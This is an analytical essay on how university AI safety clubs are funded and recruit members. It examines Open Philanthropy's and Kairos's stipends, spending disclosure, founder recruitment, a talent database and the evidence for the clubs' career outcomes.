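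Separation does not improve the arguments themselves. A second Forum post, later in August 2023, made a similar complaint about AI safety outreach. It argued that many of the people doing it were not experts in AI and could be drawn to arguments that persuade newcomers but don't hold up. For example, an organizer might quote a survey in which researchers gave AI some chance of causing a catastrophe, without mentioning how widely the experts disagreed. Members might skim the reading and remember only the conclusion. The post suggested easy remedies: doing the reading during the meeting, asking someone to summarize the argument, inviting objections and no longer treating conversations as attempts to persuade.

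The foundation funding the clubs had anticipated some of this dispute. In 2022, a reader asked Bergal whether she would rather have organizers become more ambitious or more truth-seeking. She chose truth-seeking and said the choice did not feel very close. She advised groups to aim for a small core with plenty of good discussion and to put less effort into attracting more people, although she thought outreach deserved substantial time at the start of the year. Mukobi's plan follows the advice about a small core, but its success depends on how many people the group attracts.

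The foundation's wishes were not entirely consistent. Zabel preferred organizers who were "emotionally bought into the same goals," because they would be less likely to leave or use the group for something else. An organizer who studied the evidence closely and concluded that the danger from AI was exaggerated would meet Bergal's standard but not fit Zabel's preference.

### Recruiting in 2026

By 2026 recruitment had extended from members to founders. In *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, Chin and Rodskog (2026) announced the AI Safety Seeding Initiative. The project is funded by Kairos, the nonprofit that now supports most new AI safety clubs through its Pathfinder program. Chin and Rodskog counted groups at only 37 of the top 100 American universities. In their view, there are so few because a founder currently has to know about AI safety without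 a local club, know that support exists and be willing to speak publicly about it.

Chin and Rodskog look for such people on LinkedIn, Reddit and online chat communities, convince them to start a group and help them apply to Pathfinder. They ask readers to refer students even when the chance of success is low. Candidates then have a short call to assess their "mission alignment, AI safety context, agency, and availability." This list omits open-mindedness, which was at the top of Bergal's list in 2022. The omission may mean little in a brief announcement, but a founder sets the tone of a club, and a founder who had to be talked into the job may be slow to question the recruiters' views.

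Their 36 priority schools include New York University, where Tiku reported a group in 2023. That club has either closed or doesn't meet their standard, so the earlier growth was less durable than it looked.

The methods on campus have changed little. In August 2026 the Virginia AI Security Initiative, which Chin founded at the University of Virginia, invited students to an interest meeting with dinner and to introductory fellowships on AI safety and policy. Ties to EA also remain. EA's jobs site lists the *Pathfinder Fellowship* as, among other things, a way to get more involved with EA. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!* (andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues, 2026), four undergraduates offering their services listed an EA retreat and an EA course alongside the AI safety groups they had founded.

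AI companies recruit on campus too. OpenAI's *Student Collective* gives undergraduate "Campus Leads" funding and training to run workshops on the company's products. AI safety groups are therefore not the only student groups with outside backing, but anyone who attends an OpenAI workshop will know who is behind it. AI safety clubs could be as transparent by naming their funders on each invitation.

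Recruiters have also begun to share what they know about candidates. Kairos (2026) was building Talent Commons, a database of people who have taken part in programs or applied for jobs, and testing it with several American organizations. The database would connect organizations such as the research program MATS, the policy organization Horizon and 80,000 Hours, according to a job advertisement on *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board*. Kairos says promising people get lost between programs, and it also hopes to spare candidates some repeated applications.

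The database could let one organizer's poor opinion follow a 19-year-old throughout the field. Kairos calls it "consent-first" and promises that people can see everything in their profiles, add to it and opt out at any time, which is more openness than a private reference usually allows. But Kairos doesn't explain how it obtains consent, and in a small field, a student may fear that opting out looks suspicious. It would be safer to ask people to opt in separately, after they have seen their profiles.

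Kairos has also taken over the Global Challenges Project and expected to run six workshops of about 30 people each between June and November. It considers workshops the best way it knows to get people who have already encountered AI safety to switch to working on it full-time. These people are better prepared than Banerjee was at his first retreat, but they face a bigger decision. Kairos once estimated that its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact, and now estimates five to nine months. In a footnote, it attributes the change to many more people making "highly risky lateral moves," such as dropping out of university, but doesn't say how many.

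One such student, an AI safety organizer in Atlanta, weighed the decision in *Arguments for and against me dropping out*. After a year of college, the student was putting about 40 percent of full effort into classes, down from 65, and was considering taking a single course or leaving altogether. The main reasons for leaving were the belief that transformative AI was near, poor teaching and the time classes took from AI safety work. The reasons for staying were immaturity, existing responsibilities and the possibility that a hard problem requires more education. The student admitted that the belief in short timelines was "pretty unprincipled" and planned to decide by 2027. A commenter suggested an easier major and called a degree good insurance in case AI develops more slowly.

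The commenter had the better argument. If the student is wrong about timelines, most of the harm falls on the student and very little on the organizations that gain a worker. Lorenz (2023), in *Pitfalls to consider when community-building with young people*, had already asked EA to consider the possible harm to young people. This student was at least consulting friends, family and strangers before deciding. One account cannot show how other students decide or whether anyone pressed them to leave.

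Mukobi's club was more patient at first. Commenting as GabeM, he suggested that students who found the group partway through a term could wait for the next reading group, since a short delay might not matter much compared with the time it takes to graduate. His plan also acknowledged that some members might do best to focus on their classes and have little involvement with the club. Kairos could give the same advice today and publish how many of its participants leave university and how many later return.

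## The money: amounts, disclosure and results

Readers of Tiku's article, in the Post or in the Anchorage Daily News, probably remembered the money best. She reported that Open Philanthropy had put "nearly half a billion dollars" into a pipeline of talent to fight rogue AI. The foundation's new fellowship could pay an undergraduate leader up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 toward health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for group expenses. Each figure has some basis, but together they make it seem that an ordinary club received far more than it did.

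### What the clubs received

Aaron Gertler, replying for the foundation under Lizka's post, accepted the largest figure, $500 million. He said it accurately described eight years of spending on AI, if grants for EA and existential risk are treated as partly about AI, but that less than 5 percent had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. That is less than $25 million in total, or roughly $3 million a year at most. Tiku does list think tanks, prizes and research funding among the things the half billion paid for, but "pipeline" is a misleading name for all of it, since research grants often pay people who already work in the field.

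Stanford received an unusually large amount. Luby and Edwards received $250,000 in December 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, and later another $1.5 million over two years, according to Longterm Wiki. Tiku's figure of "more than $1.5 million" is therefore right. If Gertler counted these grants as student activities, Stanford received at least 7 percent of what the foundation had spent on such activities.

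The $80,000 was a full-time rate. Gertler said it might go to a student who took a year off to organize full-time in an expensive city, and that most organizers received much less. Asya Bergal, who posts on the forum as abergal, said around the program's launch that most grants covered 15 hours a week or less. A full-time year is about 2,000 hours, so the top rate was about $40 an hour. A student who organized for 10 hours a week over a 30-week academic year would have earned about $12,000 at that rate, or about $6,750 at the bottom rate of $45,000 a year.

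This is still generous for a campus job, especially one that students in most student societies do for nothing. Tiku could have made that point with the hourly rate, without giving the impression that undergraduates earned a professional's salary for running a club. The foundation shares the blame, since Bergal admitted that its page did not say early enough that the work was part-time. She also encouraged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to consider applying, even if they would have volunteered anyway.

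The health insurance figure is probably a mistake. Open Philanthropy offered $14,050 on an early, undated version of the program's page, and only to organizers working full-time in the United States. Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, a separate program for people early in their careers, offered the same amount until it closed to applicants in September 2023. That amount consisted of $10,000 for insurance and $4,050 to cover the tax.

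The $100,000 for group expenses is harder to explain. The early page gives a usual range of $2,000 to $40,000 a year, and Gertler said nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. He shared one American organizer's $7,500 budget as typical, with about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for the annual retreat. The foundation had an interest in choosing a modest example, but this one fits the published range. Tiku may have taken her figure from the Century Fellowship, which automatically offered $100,000 a year in expenses to fellows who supported student groups. Those fellows had to work full-time, which ruled out most undergraduates. But Gertler did not call the figure wrong, so a few clubs may have received that much.

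The terms became less generous. By December 2024, Open Philanthropy was paying American undergraduates the equivalent of $21 to $27 an hour, with the top rate down by about a third. In 2025, after the stipends ended, it also stated a much lower range for ordinary group expenses.

| Source or period | Undergraduate pay | Health insurance | Group expenses per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiku's article, July 2023 | Up to $80,000 a year | $14,500 | Up to $100,000 |
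| Early program page | $45,000–$80,000 a year for full-time work | $14,050, full-time only | Usually $2,000–$40,000 |
| Program page by December 2024 | $21–$27 an hour | $10,000, full-time only | Usually $2,000–$40,000 |
| Program page in 2025 | None | None listed | Usually $2,000–$10,000 |

### Who could find out about the money

The foundation published the pay rates for organizers, and Bergal and Zabel answered questions about the program in public.

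It was harder to find out who had received what. An Open Philanthropy page last updated in April 2024 lists a total of $5,873,322 for members of the University Organizer Fellowship from 2022 to 2024. It also lists more than 100 universities and cities, an average of roughly $50,000 each over about two years. But it gives no amounts for individual campuses and rarely distinguishes AI safety groups from EA groups. MIT, one of the five universities Tiku named, does not appear, and New York University appears only through its Abu Dhabi campus. The list is not exhaustive, so MIT's absence does not show whether the foundation had paid organizers there.

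Public disclosure can deter individuals from applying for grants. Bergal also chaired the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate grantmaker, and several people told the fund that they had not applied because they didn't want a public report about themselves. She decided that reaching more applicants was worth the loss of transparency. This is a fair argument for keeping a 19-year-old's pay private, but the foundation could still have published each campus group's spending on pizza, books and retreats without naming anyone.

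Politico raised a similar problem in October 2023 about people with more influence than student organizers. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the arrangement suggested an attempt to hide the fellows' ties to the foundation. He called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from."

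Mike Levine answered that the foundation had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows. He would not say how much it had spent on them since an initial grant of about $3 million, because the number was still changing. Horizon's director did not answer when Politico asked what share of its money still came from the foundation.

Open Philanthropy disclosed more about the first group of fellows, however, than about student organizers. It published the total amount, $2,869,940, and listed the fellows with their host organizations. The difference is reasonable, because someone who may help write a law has less claim to privacy than someone who runs a reading group. But a first-year student at a reading group may not know that anyone pays the discussion leader, whereas a Senate office knows that an outside group pays its fellow's salary.

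Bergal's argument for stipends depended on students knowing about them. She hoped that paying organizers would show others that the foundation valued the work and that they could do it without huge sacrifices. By late 2024, some organizers were telling the foundation they were reluctant to discuss their stipends with other students. The program's page had information on pay, expenses and time for learning new skills, but no request for organizers to tell members about the funding. A student who takes career advice from an organizer has good reason to want to know that a foundation with a view on the matter is paying for the organizer's time.

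### Why the foundation stopped paying undergraduates

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced that undergraduates could no longer apply for stipends after 31 December 2024. The foundation would still pay for food, posters and retreats, and for full-time organizers who were not students. In January 2025, Rose added that graduate students could still receive stipends, because paying them is less unusual and their time is worth more on average. EA groups would apply to the Centre for Effective Altruism instead of Open Philanthropy.

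Rose called the decision "tough." In the foundation's surveys, organizers reported that stipends had increased their motivation, effectiveness and hours. The effect was substantial but "not enormous," although some organizers could not have organized at all without the money. Some also reported that stipends often had a mildly to moderately negative reputation on campus, or that the organizers themselves avoided the subject for fear of how it would look. Clubs in other fields rarely paid undergraduates for part-time organizing. Rose thought that students who already had to explain unconventional ideas about AI or altruism should not have to defend their pay as well.

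The surveys are limited evidence for both parts of this argument, because organizers were judging the effect of money they had received and reporting other students' opinions secondhand. Rose gave no percentages, so it is unclear how many organizers had encountered disapproval and how many only expected it.

The decision also departed from the foundation's earlier approach. In 2022, Zabel had written that the foundation generally preferred to explain its unconventional choices rather than avoid them "out of fear of social censure." Two years later, it reversed one such choice, largely because organizers found it awkward to explain.

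Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind LessWrong, objected to this. He argued that if stipends are a cost-effective way to do good, withholding them to look frugal wastes money. He also thought it made the organizers' job harder, because they would be teaching students to follow cost-effectiveness even to odd conclusions, while their funder had declined to do so because it expected those students to disapprove. Habryka saw "at least the hint of deception" in spending more overall to appear thrifty, and he expected the foundation to lose respect in the long run because of the decision. Another commenter, JWS, advised reading his remarks in the context of a wider conflict, since the foundation's main donors had apparently stopped funding Lightcone.

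Zach Stein-Perlman called the argument circular. He said the foundation had considered the clubs' reputation and concluded that they would do more good without stipends, so it was following its principle rather than compromising it. A commenter, David T, added that paid organizers may do more work than volunteers, but not enough more to justify the cost. He also said a paycheck may make organizers less effective at their main task, attracting people to altruistic work. Habryka conceded that he was inferring the foundation's view of cost-effectiveness, partly from what its staff had told him.

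The replies are right about cost. A stipend that makes an organizer work harder but puts off the students they are trying to reach may well do less good than the same money spent on something else. Habryka's worry about honesty would be serious if the foundation had invented a more flattering reason, but Rose stated the real one in public. Habryka's argument also applies better to EA clubs than to AI safety clubs, which don't teach students to judge all spending by its cost-effectiveness.

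A commenter named Jason objected on more practical grounds that running a club helps students get jobs in a competitive field, and that unpaid work favors those whose families can support them. He proposed keeping stipends for students in financial need, capped at the normal campus wage. Students could qualify by receiving need-based financial aid or by giving up a paid campus job to organize.

This was the best objection, and the foundation's own surveys supported it. Some organizers had said they could not do the work without pay. A campus wage would also be easier to defend to other students than $40 an hour. Still, the 2025 terms made no exception for undergraduates who needed the money.

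### The money moves to Kairos

In July 2025, Open Philanthropy closed its university program and handed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It was trying to move its small-grant programs elsewhere, and it thought organizers needed more active support than it had been able to give. It stressed that it still considered the organizers' work extremely valuable.

Kairos combined the funding with mentoring in its Pathfinder program and promised to keep the amounts similar. A new group would receive $500, then a longer-term budget that its organizers would draft with a mentor's help. Experienced organizers who didn't need a mentor could apply for money alone. Undergraduates would still receive no stipends, though selected graduate students might.

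Kairos also changed how the money reached the clubs. Open Philanthropy had paid group expenses into organizers' bank accounts. Under Pathfinder, a group without its own legal entity would get a card with a spending limit through its fiscal sponsor, the nonprofit BERI. Kairos expected this to simplify organizers' taxes and make spending easier to track. This is a clear improvement, because a student should not have to keep $40,000 of a club's money in a personal account.

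In October 2024, the foundation gave Kairos $886,285, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*. In 2026, Kairos announced $50 million over two years from the foundation, by then called Coefficient Giving. That is $25 million a year, which equals the most the foundation could have spent on all student activities in the eight years Gertler described.

The comparison exaggerates the growth in money for clubs, because the grant also pays for a research training program called SPAR, career workshops, a residency for non-researchers, and an incubator for new organizations. Kairos did not say how much would go to university groups, but it planned to do more for them, including hiring regional organizers who would each serve several groups and starting new groups at top universities.

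Much of the money will go to staff. Kairos had three employees in January 2026 and 12 by the time of the announcement, and it wanted 18 by the end of the year. It advertised a base salary of $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, for a generalist who would work with student organizers. The foundation used to pay a sophomore $12,000 to run a club. It now pays professionals considerably more to help students who run clubs unpaid. Experienced staff may be worth the money, and students don't have to justify staff salaries to their peers. One reader of the announcement warned that Kairos was growing quickly in many directions and might overestimate how easily it could recognize success in each.

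### What the results show

Rose wrote that the foundation's data, including recent evaluations, suggested that student groups often helped graduates move into jobs with altruistic impact, but gave no figures. Kairos has published some figures for its Pathfinder program, which grew from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100, although part of this growth probably came from taking over Open Philanthropy's program. These figures measure how many organizers Kairos supports, not how good their clubs are.

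Kairos also found about 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at what it considers core AI safety organizations after participating in its programs. An AI agent searched for past participants' current jobs, and staff then checked each result by hand. Kairos calls the count conservative, and it may be, since such a search will miss some people. But the 80 come from all its programs, including SPAR, which expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round alone. Kairos gave neither the total number of past participants nor the number who came through student clubs, so readers can't calculate a success rate for the clubs.

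Kairos believes its work is the main reason for a large fraction of these careers. It points out that it reaches people early, that many of them had no contact with other AI safety programs, and that it surveys participants before and after. These are reasonable clues, and the surveys could be quite informative if Kairos published them. But someone who has only used Kairos's programs might have joined another one without Kairos. SPAR received 6,000 applications in its latest round, and many applicants told Kairos and similar organizations that recent events involving AI had prompted their interest. At least some of these people would probably have entered the field without help.

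A commenter on Kairos's announcement questioned whether such jobs are always a good result. Better safety work may help AI companies build more capable systems faster, so a new safety researcher could make matters worse. An organizer of a university group replied, much as Mukobi had argued in his plan, that training one capabilities researcher for every safety researcher would still be worthwhile. The commenter was unpersuaded and wanted a robust program that encouraged people to leave jobs where they were doing harm. This disagreement can't be settled with Kairos's count, which covers where people work but not the effects of their work.

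The most detailed results from a single club come from Georgia Tech, one of the campuses in Tiku's article. Khire, yix and colleagues report in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026* that more than 15 members got paid fellowships or full-time jobs. They call it "an outlier year," so it is a poor guide to what other clubs achieve. The count also mixes temporary fellowships with permanent jobs. Members secured a Horizon fellowship, several places in SPAR and grants from Coefficient Giving, among other opportunities. Some of the club's success therefore comes from members entering other programs that the same foundation has paid for.

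The club accepted about 170 people into its introductory courses that year, including some who were not students. About half of those in the technical courses were still attending at the end, compared with 85 percent in the policy courses. A separate fast-paced program for learning technical skills did worse. Only two of its roughly 40 participants still work with the club, and the organizers have shut the program down. Few clubs publish their failures this openly, which makes this club's reported successes more credible.

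The club does seem to have contributed to some of those successes. One student met an organizer at a dinner, became an organizer within about a week, completed a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR. But the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative also reports that almost everyone who completed a competitive fellowship, or is likely to stay in the field, had shown an interest in AI safety early on. The club may have helped them get further, or it may have given most of its attention to people who were going to succeed anyway. Its organizers recommend concentrating on such people, which makes the two explanations even harder to tell apart.

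A lottery could separate them. The technical course received 150 applications in the fall and accepted about 58 people. The organizers admit their selection was noisy and that they turned away several excellent applicants. They could have admitted the strongest candidates as usual, drawn lots among the borderline ones, and compared the two groups' careers a few years later. One club would have too few borderline applicants for a clear answer, but Kairos supports enough clubs to combine their results.
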